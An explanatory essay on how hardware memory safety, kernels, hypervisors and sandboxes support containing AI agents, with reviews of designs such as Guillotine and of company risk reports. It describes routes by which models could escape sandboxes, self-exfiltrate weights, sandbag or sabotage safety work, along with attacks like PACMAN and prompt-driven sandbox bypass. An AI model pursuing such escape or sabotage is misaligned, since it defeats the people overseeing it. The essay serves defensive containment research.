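# Hardware memory safety as a foundation for containing capable AI agents

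## What stands between an AI agent and the machine it runs on?

Hardware memory safety refers to processor features that check, while a program runs, whether the program may access the memory it is about to use. Arm, whose processor designs are in nearly all phones, offers two such features, pointer authentication and memory tagging. CHERI, a research design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, goes further by replacing ordinary pointers, which are just numbers giving locations in memory, with pointers that carry limits on their use and that software cannot forge. Engineers developed these features to protect phones, browsers and servers from human attackers.

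Hardware memory safety may have a second use in containing AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model chooses, and many agents now write and run code. Containment means limiting what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do, through barriers it does not control. Some companies already prefer this to relying on the model's good behaviour. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a trade-off Microsoft faced with an agent for its Azure cloud. Human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, while standing credentials made it more autonomous but less safe. Microsoft therefore moved control out of the model and into the software environment around it. That environment is mostly an ordinary operating system on an ordinary processor, and a memory error in either can let the agent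 escape.

### The layers beneath an agent

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails. The model, which usually runs on other machines in a data centre, outputs a command as text to run the test. A program called the harness receives the text and starts the command on the machine where the agent works. From then on, the thing to contain is an ordinary process (a running program with its own memory) and any further processes it starts.

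The first barrier is a sandbox, a set of rules about which files the process may open, which network addresses it may contact and what it may request from the operating system. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes the rules for the Chrome security team's own bug-hunting agents. The agents run on locked-down machines without general internet access. A separate system intercepts every network request and checks the program and the destination against a list of permitted ones. The team also bars subagents from files outside their assigned source directories. Rules like these fail if the people who write them leave a gap or the software that applies them has a bug.

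Many operators also put the process in a container, which gives it a private view of the file system, the network and the list of running programs. This adds a second layer of protection against some mistakes. But a container shares the kernel of its host machine, as Sekaran and Selajev point out in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*. On Linux the same kernel enforces both the sandbox and the container, so one bad enough kernel bug defeats both.

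The kernel is the core of the operating system. A process cannot use the disk or the network directly. It makes a system call, a request to the kernel, and the kernel either carries out the request or rejects it. The kernel also maintains the tables that record which memory belongs to which process. All of this depends on the code of the kernel and of every device driver loaded into it being correct.

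A hypervisor adds a barrier that does not depend on the agent's kernel. It runs virtual machines, each with its own kernel, and keeps them apart from each other and from the host. An agent that takes over its virtual machine's kernel still controls only that virtual machine. Docker's sandboxes for coding agents are microVMs, small virtual machines that start quickly, and Docker now rents out hosted ones too, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026). Google's gVisor instead puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. InfoQ's *Google Donates Agent Substrate and gVisor to the CNCF* (2026) lists gVisor among the important components of Google's infrastructure for agents.

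The processor is the lowest layer. It runs application code in a restricted mode and the kernel in a privileged one, and checks every memory access against tables filled in by the kernel and hypervisor. This protection depends on the tables being correct, and on the processor's firmware and design. An ordinary processor checks only whether a process may use a given page of memory, commonly 4,096 bytes, and not whether the program is accessing the intended object within that page.

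### How memory corruption works

A program might store a user's name in a buffer, a stretch of memory 64 bytes long. The next byte holds a permission, which is 0 if the user may only read a file and 1 if the user may also change it. The program copies in a 65-byte name without checking its length.

```
            bytes 0 to 63                byte 64
before      name buffer, empty           permission = 0
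the write   65 bytes, starting at byte 0
after       first 64 bytes of the name   permission = 65th byte of the name
```

The processor's check passes and the program doesn't crash, because both objects belong to the same process and very probably to the same page. If the last byte is 1, the program continues with a permission nobody granted. Programmers call this error an out-of-bounds write, and protection against access outside an object's bounds is called spatial safety.

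The same damage can happen with every write inside its bounds:

```
1. The program allocates a block for the name.      P points to the block.
2. The program frees the block.                     P still points to it.
3. The program allocates a permission record,
   and the memory allocator reuses the block.       P and Q both point to it.
4. The program writes a new name through P.         The permission record changes.
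```

This is a use after free. By the definition in the vulnerability database GCVE, the old pointer is invalid because the memory now belongs to the code that uses the new one. Protection against this error is called temporal safety. Spatial and temporal errors need different fixes, as the work on Chrome's C++ code illustrates. Google reports that 97% of first-party Chrome code now compiles without triggering strict warnings about unsafe buffers, which address spatial errors. For temporal errors, it is deploying a separate mechanism in the browser's graphics code. Google hopes this mechanism will neutralise up to 90% of the use-after-free flaws on one critical thread, and it accepts slower code in return.

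Both diagrams show memory corruption, an unintended change to memory that an attacker may be able to control. Attackers can use it to crash a program at will, the first example in the NSA's *Software Memory Safety* (2023), and in some cases to run their own code. In the toy program, only the programmer's original instructions run, but they run on altered data. Security researchers call this a data-only attack, and defences that guard only the order in which code runs don't stop it.

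### Why an error in a kernel or hypervisor matters more

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. "Trusted" here means that the claim depends on these parts, not that they have been shown to be reliable.

The claim that an agent in a container cannot read another customer's files depends on the whole host kernel, including its drivers, so all of that code is in the trusted computing base. The failing test is outside the base, as is any image viewer or compiler the agent starts. A memory error in the viewer gives an attacker only the access the sandbox already allowed the viewer. But the kernel keeps every process's permissions as data in its own memory, so the permission byte in the toy example could be the record of what the agent may do. A comparable error in a hypervisor can expose every virtual machine on the host.

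Moving the agent into a microVM removes the agent's own kernel from the base for that claim and adds the hypervisor. This is usually an improvement, because a hypervisor does less than a full kernel and has fewer ways to reach it. The host kernel sometimes stays in the base, though. KVM, Linux's built-in hypervisor, is part of the host kernel, and the gain is that code inside the virtual machine can reach much less of that kernel. Hypervisors can also have the errors shown in the diagrams. In July 2026, GCVE listed a use-after-free in Microsoft's Hyper-V that let an attacker gain privileges, with the technical impact marked "total" and no known exploitation.

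Browsers offer the best public record of how well-built sandboxes hold up against attackers, because browser makers have assumed for years that the code inside the sandbox will fail. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the zero-days of 2025, vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a fix was public. Google's analysts found that none of the browser sandbox escapes among them attacked a general weakness of the browser sandbox itself. The escapes went through the underlying operating system or through components specific to the device's hardware. Those they describe include use-after-free errors in Android's runtime and a graphics library, and an out-of-bounds write in a different graphics library. Operating systems accounted for 39 of the year's 90 zero-days, up from 31 in 2024, while browsers' share fell below a tenth.

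The main benefit of layers is that an attacker often needs several flaws in a row. SecurityWeek notes that a use-after-free bug in Chrome allows a sandbox escape only when combined with a flaw in the operating system or in a privileged part of the browser. But layers also add overhead. *Memory safety*, a page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that the process is the smallest unit the browser can isolate and that each process uses significant resources, especially on phones. The component that handles network traffic therefore serves many websites at once, although the project would like to split it up. Within a single process, ordinary hardware does not separate objects from one another.

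### Failures with no memory error

A program can respect every memory bound and lifetime and still let an agent escape through a logic flaw, an error in what the program permits. One of the 2025 browser escapes exploited such a flaw on Windows. The software that passes messages between processes failed to validate a special value, so a sandboxed process gained access it should not have had. Google's bug-hunting agents found what looks like another logic flaw, more than 13 years old, through which a compromised page could get the browser to read local files. Charrier and colleagues observe that vendors have particular trouble detecting design flaws because the software is doing what its designers intended.

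Misconfiguration can let an agent do something nobody wanted even when every layer works correctly. The operator might leave a network route open, or leave a password where the agent can read it. The standing credentials in Jaloza's account are a risk of this type, and no processor feature can determine whether access should have been granted. Side channels are a separate problem because they leak information through timing, power use or shared hardware, without any forbidden read or write.

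### How common memory-safety errors are

The most commonly quoted figure for the share of vulnerabilities caused by memory-safety errors is 70%, but it is old. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) reported that these errors caused about 70% of the vulnerabilities to which the company assigned a public identifier each year. Chromium's undated page also gives about 70%, for 912 high-severity or critical bugs since 2015, with use after free making up half of the memory errors. Google's *An update on memory safety in Chrome* (2021) dates that finding to 2020. People still cite both figures as though they were current. Mhassni (2026), for example, repeats them in the present tense in *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs*, an article for Intel, which sells hardware defences against such errors.

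Microsoft's share has probably dropped since. ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*, which covers a June 2025 guide from the US agencies NSA and CISA, puts it at 70% in 2016 and 50% more recently.

Android has the best data on memory-safety errors over time, and the steepest decline. According to Google (2024), these errors made up 76% of Android vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019, according to The Hacker News (2025), to a projected 36 for 2024, so the shrinking share isn't only due to growth in other flaws. The counts and percentages together imply that Android's other vulnerabilities did increase over the same years, from roughly 70 to somewhat over 110.

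Google reduced memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android by changing how its developers wrote new code. From about 2019 they wrote more and more of it in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which rejects most memory errors before the program runs, and left most of the old C and C++ in place. This works because vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code. If they have an average lifetime of λ years, the fraction that survives to age t is e^(−t/λ). With λ at 2.5 years, the value in Google's simulation, new code should have e², or about 7.4, times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. An academic study of open-source software points to longer lifetimes and a ratio of 3.4. With either ratio, once developers add less new unsafe code, the number of vulnerabilities falls as people find and fix those in the old code.

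Vander Stoep also reports that Android's C and C++ code has historically had close to 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, while its roughly five million lines of Rust had produced one in total. The team caught that one before release, and Android's memory allocator would have made it unexploitable anyway. The Rust rate is uncertain because it rests on a single bug, and the Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to search it. But the gap is large enough that Rust's rate would still be lower after a large correction.

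All these numbers depend on how hard people looked for bugs. Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases in mid-2026, more than in the previous 23 releases combined, after they used AI models to search the code. Google does not break that total down by type. Another measure is which bugs attackers exploit. Charrier and colleagues attribute roughly 35% of the zero-days exploited in 2025 to memory-safety errors. Nearly half of the year's zero-days were in business software and network appliances, where attackers often have simpler ways in, such as sending a command that the device fails to filter. Use after free remained a leading route into browsers and kernels.

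The kernels matter most for containment, and they have changed the least. Microsoft (2019) explains that kernel developers stayed with unsafe languages because most safe languages rely on a garbage collector, a background process that reclaims unused memory, and its overhead is too high for a kernel. Rust doesn't need a garbage collector, but its use in kernels is recent. Android got its first production Rust driver only with version 6.12 of its Linux kernel. Linux also runs most cloud servers, and most of its code is still C.

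## How far do arguments for containing AI rely on operating systems and hardware?

How much it matters that Linux is mostly C depends on what an operator needs the kernel to do. Take the coding agent that investigates a failing test, and suppose its operator promises a customer that the agent cannot send the customer's source code to a stranger. The promise needs four premises:

1. The agent can affect anything outside only through the channels the operator gave it.
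2. The barriers around those channels hold, whatever the agent does.
3. The operator has configured the barriers as intended.
4. The permitted channels do not themselves allow the harm.

If all four are true, the agent cannot send the code. If one is false, the agent may still not send it, because it may never look for the gap. But that depends on the model's behavior, and containment was supposed to work however the model behaves.

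| Premise | What it rests on | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Only the given channels | Kernel, hypervisor and processor, plus any tool that runs outside the barrier | A forgotten service, or a side channel in shared hardware |
| The barriers hold | The kernel for a sandbox or container; the hypervisor and processor for a virtual machine | A memory error, a logic flaw or a fault in the chip |
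| Configured as intended | People, and the software that applies their settings | An open network route, or a password in a readable file |
| Permitted channels are safe | The services at the other end | An approved website that also accepts uploads from anyone |

Hardware memory safety mainly supports the claim that the barriers hold, and it helps only against failures that start with a memory error.

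Some designers assume that the kernel is sound. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a sandbox for agents on developers' own Linux machines that uses two kernel features, Landlock and seccomp, to limit which files, network ports and system calls a process can use. They treat the host kernel as trusted and put kernel vulnerabilities and side channels out of scope. They work this way for speed. An agent may start dozens of short commands a minute, and their sandbox takes about 6 milliseconds to start one, compared with roughly 100 for a Firecracker microVM and 300 for a Docker container. At 30 commands a minute, Docker would add nine seconds of waiting and Sandlock about a fifth of a second.

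The safety of permitted channels can also depend on the kernel. Wang and Zheng point out that an agent allowed to contact a legitimate service can sometimes reach an attacker through the same network address. They suggest splitting a task into stages, with one that reads private data without a network connection and another that has the connection but never sees the data. The kernel enforces this split, so a kernel bug could undo it.

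### From confined programs to contained AI

Butler Lampson described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote, and wants to be sure the program won't pass the data on. Lampson listed ways it might, such as writing a file for the program's owner to read later, hiding information in the customer's bill, or varying its load on the machine so that another program could read a message in the changes. He called this last kind of leak a covert channel.

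Lampson relied on the supervisor, roughly what people now call the kernel, to enforce the rules. He asked what could still leak from a machine that worked correctly, which depends on whether the known channels are the only ones and whether the permitted ones are safe. Memory corruption has little to do with that question.

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy asked how researchers could safely test an artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's, without knowing its motives or how capable it was. Such a system might tamper with the test environment, copy itself to the internet or persuade its operators to do something dangerous. They surveyed the mechanisms available for building a container and, because they could not assume the machine was secure, treated the weaknesses of those mechanisms as part of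 the problem.

The difference comes from the program being contained. Somebody had to write any trick in Lampson's program beforehand, but a capable AI system can examine its surroundings as it runs and look for a flaw that nobody planned for.

### Guillotine's separate hardware

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose a hypervisor for models that could cause a catastrophe, and processors made to support it. They assume an attacker that studies its sandbox to learn how to escape, and also aim to stop a model from improving itself without limit.

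An ordinary hypervisor is poorly suited to containing this attacker because it shares processor cores with the virtual machines it controls. The caches in a core, which hold recently used data, can contain traces of both. A virtual machine can use those traces as a side channel to learn about the hypervisor, even without permission to read the hypervisor's memory.

Guillotine therefore gives the hypervisor and the model separate cores and memory. No wires connect the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores do connect to the model's cores and memory, so the hypervisor can pause the model, read and change its memory, or switch off its cores. It can also stop the model's cores from creating new executable code or overwriting existing code.

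The model's cores can use a network card, disk or GPU only by writing a request into a small area of shared memory and signaling a hypervisor core, which checks the request and carries it out. Mickens and colleagues call each of these channels a port. All of the model's inputs and outputs go through ports, so the hypervisor can record them.

This removes one way for memory corruption to defeat isolation. On an ordinary machine, the barrier between two memories is a table that software fills in. A memory error can change that table, but it cannot add a wire between memories that the hardware keeps separate. The hypervisor still has to read requests from an untrusted model, though, and a memory error in the code that reads them could give the model control of a hypervisor core. Mickens and colleagues want developers to prove mathematically that the hypervisor has no such errors, which they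 concede is a lot of work. Separate cores reduce the amount of code that needs protection from memory errors, but the remaining code needs it just as much.

Guillotine also needs a detector to identify when a model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box, although it is part of the trusted computing base. They sketch several ways to build one, such as screening the model's outputs or examining its internal calculations. Guillotine supplies the detector with good data and a way to act on its results, but does not ensure that those results are correct.

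Physical and institutional safeguards provide a backup in case the computer fails. The system has six levels of isolation. The mildest lets the model use its ports normally. Stricter levels cut off the ports, then disconnect power and network cables, and the last destroys the installation by fire, flooding or similar means. If the hypervisor and the administrators' console lose contact, the system goes offline automatically.

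Seven administrators control how tightly the model is confined. Loosening the confinement takes five votes and tightening it takes three, so a model that had persuaded four administrators could not loosen its own confinement, and the other three could still tighten it. Because the hardware cannot make companies buy it, laws would have to require them to run dangerous models on such machines, and inspectors would visit to check that nobody had altered the hardware.

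*Guillotine* presents a design but no working system or measurements. Mickens and colleagues accept that it would make models more expensive to run. The added cost could be considerable, because GPUs do most of a model's calculations and every request to a GPU would pass through a hypervisor core.

### Three designs in use

Guillotine confines the model, while most current products confine only the code that the model runs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes three versions of this second approach in *How we contain Claude across products*. It had first relied on users to approve its coding agent's actions, but they approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up.

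| Product | Barrier around the code | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, the chat service | gVisor container on a server | gVisor, the host kernel and the processor |
| Claude Code, for programmers | Operating-system sandbox on the user's computer | The user's kernel and processor, and the program that decides when to apply the sandbox |
| Claude Cowork, for office work | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The hypervisor, the host system and the processor |

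The chat service runs code in a container whose files last only for the session. No code runs on the user's computer, so the container is meant to protect Anthropic's servers and isolate customers from one another.

Claude Code needs the user's files and tools, so it runs on the user's machine. Its sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, but blocks network access by default. Adding the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. The user's kernel enforces these limits, but a privileged program outside the sandbox decides which commands they apply to. Anthropic warns that a persuasive hidden instruction or a tired user can get that program to run a command without the sandbox, which would require no fault in the kernel.

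Claude Cowork is for people who can't be expected to judge a technical command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their judgment. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, using the hypervisor that comes with macOS or Windows. On the user's computer, the virtual machine can access only the folder the user chose and a settings folder, and the user's passwords and keys stay outside it.

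An agent might gain full control inside that virtual machine, including its kernel. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms and says two would survive, because they are enforced from outside the virtual machine's kernel. The other four depend on the kernel the agent would control. Anthropic kept those four minimal because it relies on the outer layers for the rest. The agent could not read a password that never entered the virtual machine, but it could read the temporary access token that Anthropic gives the virtual machine for each session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own access.

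After an outside researcher showed that data could leave through an approved address, Anthropic added a filter inside the virtual machine to check requests to its own service. Anthropic says the filter had to go there because Cowork requests look like any others when they reach its servers. This filter stops an agent that follows a malicious instruction, but it gives much less assurance against one that has taken over the kernel.

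Anthropic has also moved some of the product out of the virtual machine. The harness originally ran inside it, so the whole product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the harness to the host and left only the code execution inside. It also moved out some tools that connect Claude to other software. Anthropic says that moving the harness had minimal security impact, since the virtual machine still confines the code. That seems right for the code, but the hypervisor doesn't restrict tools on the host, which can do whatever the host allows.

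Stronger isolation also made monitoring harder. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software had no access to activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets them collect event logs afterwards, but admits that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

In Anthropic's experience, the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp have been dependable, while the newer software it built around them has failed. This is evidence against making hardware memory safety the first priority, though it comes from one company and mostly from agents that were not trying hard to break a kernel. Anthropic itself has since cited a case in which OpenAI's models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability.

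### How much weight risk reports give to isolation

A company's risk report shows what it is prepared to rely on. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model strong in cybersecurity that the company released to a limited set of customers in April 2026. For each danger, the report assesses how likely the model is to attempt the harmful action and how likely an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. It concludes that the overall risk is very low, but higher than for earlier models.

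Isolation should matter most for self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights, the numbers that make it work, to an outside computer and runs there. Anthropic weighs four reasons for thinking this unlikely to cause major harm:

| Reason | Weight |
|---|---|
| The model probably has no tendency to try | Moderate |
| An escaped model could do only limited harm | Moderate |
| Monitoring of the model's use inside the company | Weak |
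| Security around the weights, other blocking measures and later review | Weak |

"Weak" here describes how much a reason adds to the argument, and Anthropic still thinks these blocking measures make any single attempt somewhat unlikely to succeed. But it says the sandboxes used in training and testing may sometimes have configuration errors that would let a model as capable as Mythos Preview escape. For its most autonomous internal agents, the company uses either a sandbox or an automatic filter on commands. It had tested neither against the dangers in the report, and thought the model could probably get past at least one.

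The company's protection for the weights is designed to stop criminals and other attackers without government backing, but not state attackers who can combine several zero-days. Excluding those state attackers is harder to justify once the agent inside the system is good at finding vulnerabilities.

Isolation also gets little weight because four of the six dangers in the report involve work the model has permission to do: performing badly on safety research, sabotaging it, putting hidden weaknesses into code and corrupting the training data of later models. A flawless hypervisor would not prevent any of these, because the model would cause the harm through access it is allowed to have. Only self-exfiltration and running a hidden copy inside the company clearly require the model to get around a barrier. Anthropic says its conclusions depend in significant part on evidence about alignment,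 meaning whether the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

The next report came out on 14 August 2026 and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It still relies on evidence about the models' behaviour. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary, the central claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. Many of the other claims follow from this one. If the models cannot hide misbehaviour well, and Anthropic has seen little serious misbehaviour, there probably is little. The inference fails if the models are better at hiding misbehaviour than the tests suggest.

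Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from very low to low. In its documentation for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August report again lists sandboxes among the blocking measures and again warns of misconfiguration. He would rather Anthropic assume that a model can escape than treat each escape as a separate mistake, and says one part of the report mostly makes that assumption.

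Two weeks later, Anthropic gave isolation a larger role. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it acknowledges that its cybersecurity tests had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. It moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation. It had already been using its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, and it now had unreleased models make further attempts to break out of its virtual machines so that it could fix what they found. It also asked outside testers to let a model attack the sandbox before a test begins, without internet access and preferably inside a second sandbox. But most of the changes concern monitoring, clearer instructions and training, and Anthropic points out that containment does not explain why a model took a dangerous action.

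Monitoring also depends on the operating system and hardware, though less than a sandbox does. If the log is kept on the agent's own machine, an agent that takes over the kernel can change the log. A record kept by the servers that run the model is safer, because it captures each command as the model issues it. But it may miss what a program does after a command starts it.

### Whether hardware is a floor

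Containment depends on the processor and kernel. An agent that takes over the host kernel also defeats the sandbox and the container. But a sound processor is not enough, because it cannot correct a badly written network rule.

The value of better hardware depends on how likely agents are to break the barriers around them. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a deployment has a 10% chance of a serious configuration error, a 5% chance that the agent breaks a barrier and a 10% chance that it does harm through a permitted channel. If these are independent, containment holds with probability 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 77%. Perfect barriers would raise that only to 81%. If agents became good enough at finding flaws to break the barrier half the time, containment would hold in only about 40% of cases, and perfect barriers would double that. Hardware memory safety would provide only part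 of either gain, because some barriers fail without a memory error.

The upper layers also protect the lower ones, which the comparison to a floor misses. When a sandbox blocks a system call, the agent cannot use a bug in the kernel code behind that call. A kernel with many flaws may therefore be adequate under a strict sandbox but dangerous under a loose one, so the effect of a hardware defence depends partly on how much of the kernel the agent can reach.

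Safeguards also don't all rely on the same operating system and hardware. Anthropic now blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. If a separate machine enforces such a rule, an agent with full control of its own host still has to get past that machine. Guillotine's cable cutters work on the same principle. But a separate network filter has its own kernel and processor, and if it runs the same software as the agent's host, one flaw may be enough to defeat both.

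## What does pointer authentication guarantee?

A memory error in a kernel initially lets an attacker only change some memory. To take over the kernel, the attacker usually has to change which instructions it runs, often by overwriting a pointer that determines where execution continues. Arm's pointer authentication is meant to detect the overwritten pointer before the processor follows it. Arm announced the feature in 2016, and Apple has built it into its processors since 2018.

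### How a processor signs a pointer

Attackers often target the return address, the address where the program continues after a called function finishes. The program often saves it on the stack, a region of memory that also holds local buffers. If the 64-byte name buffer from the earlier example is on the stack, a long enough name can run past its end and replace a return address. By replacing several, an attacker can run pieces of the program's own code in sequence, a technique called return-oriented programming.

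Pointer authentication makes use of spare room in the pointer. Pointers on these processors have 64 bits, but a memory address needs fewer. On a Linux system with 48-bit addresses, the layout is:

```
bits       63 to 56    55      54 to 48       47 to 0
unsigned   label       half    unused         address
signed     label       half    check value    address
```

Bit 55 separates the kernel's half of the address space from the half that programs use. Software can use the top eight bits for labels of its own, including those of memory tagging. The remaining seven bits hold the check value, or pointer authentication code. Qualcomm's *Pointer Authentication on ARMv8.3* (2017) explains the design, to which Qualcomm contributed the cipher. For a return address it works like this:

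1. As the function starts, the processor feeds three numbers into the cipher: the return address, a 128-bit secret key and a 64-bit context value. The context here is the current position of the stack.
2. The processor shortens the result to fit the spare bits and writes it there. This is called signing.
3. The program saves the signed pointer in memory, where a memory error might change it.
4. Before the function returns, the processor repeats the calculation on whatever pointer it finds in memory and compares the two check values.
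5. If they match, the processor clears the check value and continues from the address. If they differ, the program normally crashes.

The keys stay in processor registers that ordinary programs cannot read, so an attacker who can read all of a program's memory still cannot calculate a check value. Two of the five keys are for signing pointers to code, two are for pointers to data, and one is for signing other data. The context value ties a pointer to the circumstances in which the program signed it, so a pointer copied from one place should fail the check in another.

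### Which pointers programs sign

The processor signs a pointer only when it runs an instruction to do so, so which pointers are protected depends on the compiler and the operating system. The signed pointers listed in Apple's *Operating system integrity* include return addresses, function pointers and several kinds of pointer that C++ and Objective-C programs use to find their functions. But Clang, the compiler used for Apple's scheme, leaves pointers to ordinary data unsigned by default, according to LLVM's *Pointer Authentication*.

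Linux and other platforms that use its program format sign only return addresses, according to the January 2026 talk *Experimenting with the AArch64 Pointer Authentication (Pauth) ABI on bare-metal* (Smith, 2026). Older processors ignore the instructions that do this, so the same program runs on old and new processors. Signing every code pointer would require newer processors, and all programs and libraries would have to agree on how to sign each kind of pointer. LLVM has an experimental version of this, but no public system has adopted it. Smith says projects are waiting for the tools, while toolmakers are waiting for projects that want them.

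### The odds of a lucky guess

With *b* check bits, only one of the 2^b possible values is right, so a random guess passes with probability 2^(−b). For 16 bits, that is 1 in 65,536.

The number of bits varies because the check value gets only what the address leaves over. If an address takes *n* bits, there are 63 − *n* check bits, or 55 − *n* when the system reserves the top byte for labels. The kernel sets *n* according to how much memory it needs to address. Linux kernel documentation's *Pointer authentication in AArch64 Linux* gives the 48-bit case, *PACStack* (2019) the 39-bit one, and *CryptSan* (2022) a measurement on a Mac with Apple's M1 chip:

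| System | Address bits | Top byte reserved? | Check bits | Chance per guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, 39-bit addresses | 39 | Yes | 16 | 1 in 65,536 |
| Linux, 48-bit addresses | 48 | Yes | 7 | 1 in 128 |
| macOS on an M1 | 47 | No | 16 | 1 in 65,536 |
| Widest addresses in the original design | 52 | Yes | 3 | 1 in 8 |

Servers tend to need wider addresses than phones, so the machines most likely to run agents may well have the shorter check values.

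Even a short check value is useful as long as a wrong guess crashes the program. When the program restarts, the kernel gives it new random keys, so the attacker faces the same odds on each attempt. With a *b*-bit check value, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − 2^(−b))^k. After 100 attempts, that is about 0.15% with 16 bits, but 54% with seven. *PACMAN* (Ravichandran, Na and colleagues, 2022) points out that frequent crashes are also easy for monitoring software to notice. In a kernel, a wrong guess can crash the whole machine, including the attacker's own process. If wrong guesses didn't cause crashes, an attacker could try all 65,536 possible values of a 16-bit check.

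Some programs make guessing easier by keeping their keys after a crash. On Linux, a process that copies itself passes its keys to the copy. Qualcomm warned about servers that use such copies as workers to handle requests, because every replacement for a crashed worker has the same keys. An attacker can then rule out one value per crash and will find the right one within 65,536 tries. Qualcomm suggested that each worker reload its program to get new keys, or that the kernel kill every process that shares keys with the one that failed.

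In early versions of pointer authentication, a failed check only made the pointer invalid, so the program didn't crash until it used the pointer. LLVM warns that a program may be able to recover from this kind of error, which could let attackers learn whether they had guessed the pointer's signature correctly. Newer processors can stop the program at the check, and on older ones, compilers have to add instructions to do this.

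### What the guarantee leaves out

If an attacker cannot get the keys, trick the program into signing a pointer of the attacker's choice, or test a guess without risking a crash, a forged pointer passes the check with a probability of about 2^(−b), where b is the number of bits in the authentication code. This protection is probabilistic, whereas deterministic protection always stops a defined kind of access.

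Pointer authentication protects against forged pointers, but it doesn't prevent the memory errors that make forgery possible. If the long name overwrites a signed return address, the write still happens, and the program crashes only when the function tries to return. Signing would not prevent the use after free described earlier either. The check value depends on the pointer, not on what the memory now holds, so a signed pointer to a freed block would still pass. *Pointing in the Right Direction* (2018) notes that the memory access through an authenticated pointer is itself unprotected.

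In the original name-buffer example, the 65th byte changes a permission but no pointer, so pointer authentication has nothing to check. Qualcomm describes two realistic versions of this data-only attack. An attacker can change the kernel's record of which user owns a process to gain full privileges, or change a value that records whether someone has logged in. This is a serious gap for containment because the kernel's record of what an agent may do is the same kind of data. Programs can use the fifth key to sign selected data, as Apple does for the saved state of kernel threads. But the program has to sign the data again after each legitimate change, which is hard to do for everything a kernel stores.

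An attacker may also reuse a pointer that the program signed. Qualcomm expected most attacks on pointer authentication to swap one signed pointer for another. The context value limits which swaps work, but contexts repeat. According to *Protecting the stack with PACed canaries* (2019), a return address signed earlier can replace a later one if the stack was at the same position both times.

This problem is larger for C function pointers. C lets programs copy them freely between memory locations, so a compiler can't include their location in the context. By default, according to LLVM, Clang signs them all the same way, even when the functions have very different types. Programmers can manually give important function pointers distinct contexts. Apple's scheme is stricter for C++ function tables, where the context combines each entry's location with a number derived from the function's name.

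### PACMAN

In 2022, Ravichandran and colleagues at MIT published PACMAN, an attack that tests guesses at a pointer's check value without causing crashes. It exploits speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by predicting which instructions a program will need, running them early, and discarding the results if the prediction was wrong. A check that fails during discarded work doesn't crash anything, but it can affect the processor's internal state in ways that another program can detect through timing. PACMAN uses this side channel to distinguish right check values from wrong ones.

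The team tested the attack on Apple's M1 by having an ordinary program attack the kernel. Each guess took 2.69 milliseconds on average, so trying all 65,536 values would take about 2.94 minutes. In 50 trials on a machine that was also browsing websites and making video calls, the attack found the right value 45 times and found no value the other five. The researchers then used the method to make the kernel run a function of their choice.

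The researchers demonstrated the attack on a Mac they had modified. According to the project's page, MIT CSAIL's *PACMAN Attacking ARM Pointer Authentication with Speculative Execution*, they first loaded a kernel extension that added an artificial memory error and a piece of code with the weakness PACMAN needs. They say an attacker could find both in the ordinary kernel, and their paper reports that suitable code is common, but the demonstration did not include finding a real memory error. Their figure for the attack's speed was a preliminary estimate based on a very short system call. PACMAN finds the check value for one chosen pointer at a time and does not reveal the keys, although Marvell's *Security Advisory* (2022) says it does. MIT CSAIL knew of no use by real attackers.

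PACMAN also requires the attacker to run unprivileged code on the target machine and time it precisely. The first requirement is an obstacle for someone attacking a stranger's laptop, but a coding agent meets it because it is designed to run code.

Apple said that the issue posed no immediate risk to users and was "insufficient to bypass operating system security protections on its own", according to InfoQ (2022). That is correct, since an attacker still needs a memory error, but pointer authentication is meant to stop attackers who already have one. Arm found that nine of its own processor designs were also vulnerable, including the Neoverse V1 and N2 for servers. Marvell, which sells a chip with N2 cores, confirmed that the chip was affected but still saw some value in pointer authentication as an extra obstacle.

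The weakness is in the hardware, so software updates could only work around it. Arm published a replacement code sequence for programs that check pointers, and it also defined a new processor feature. Maydell describes the feature in *target/arm*, a change to the QEMU emulator. On a processor with this feature, speculative use of a pointer leaves materially the same traces in the caches whether the check passes or fails, so the attacker cannot tell a right guess from a wrong one.

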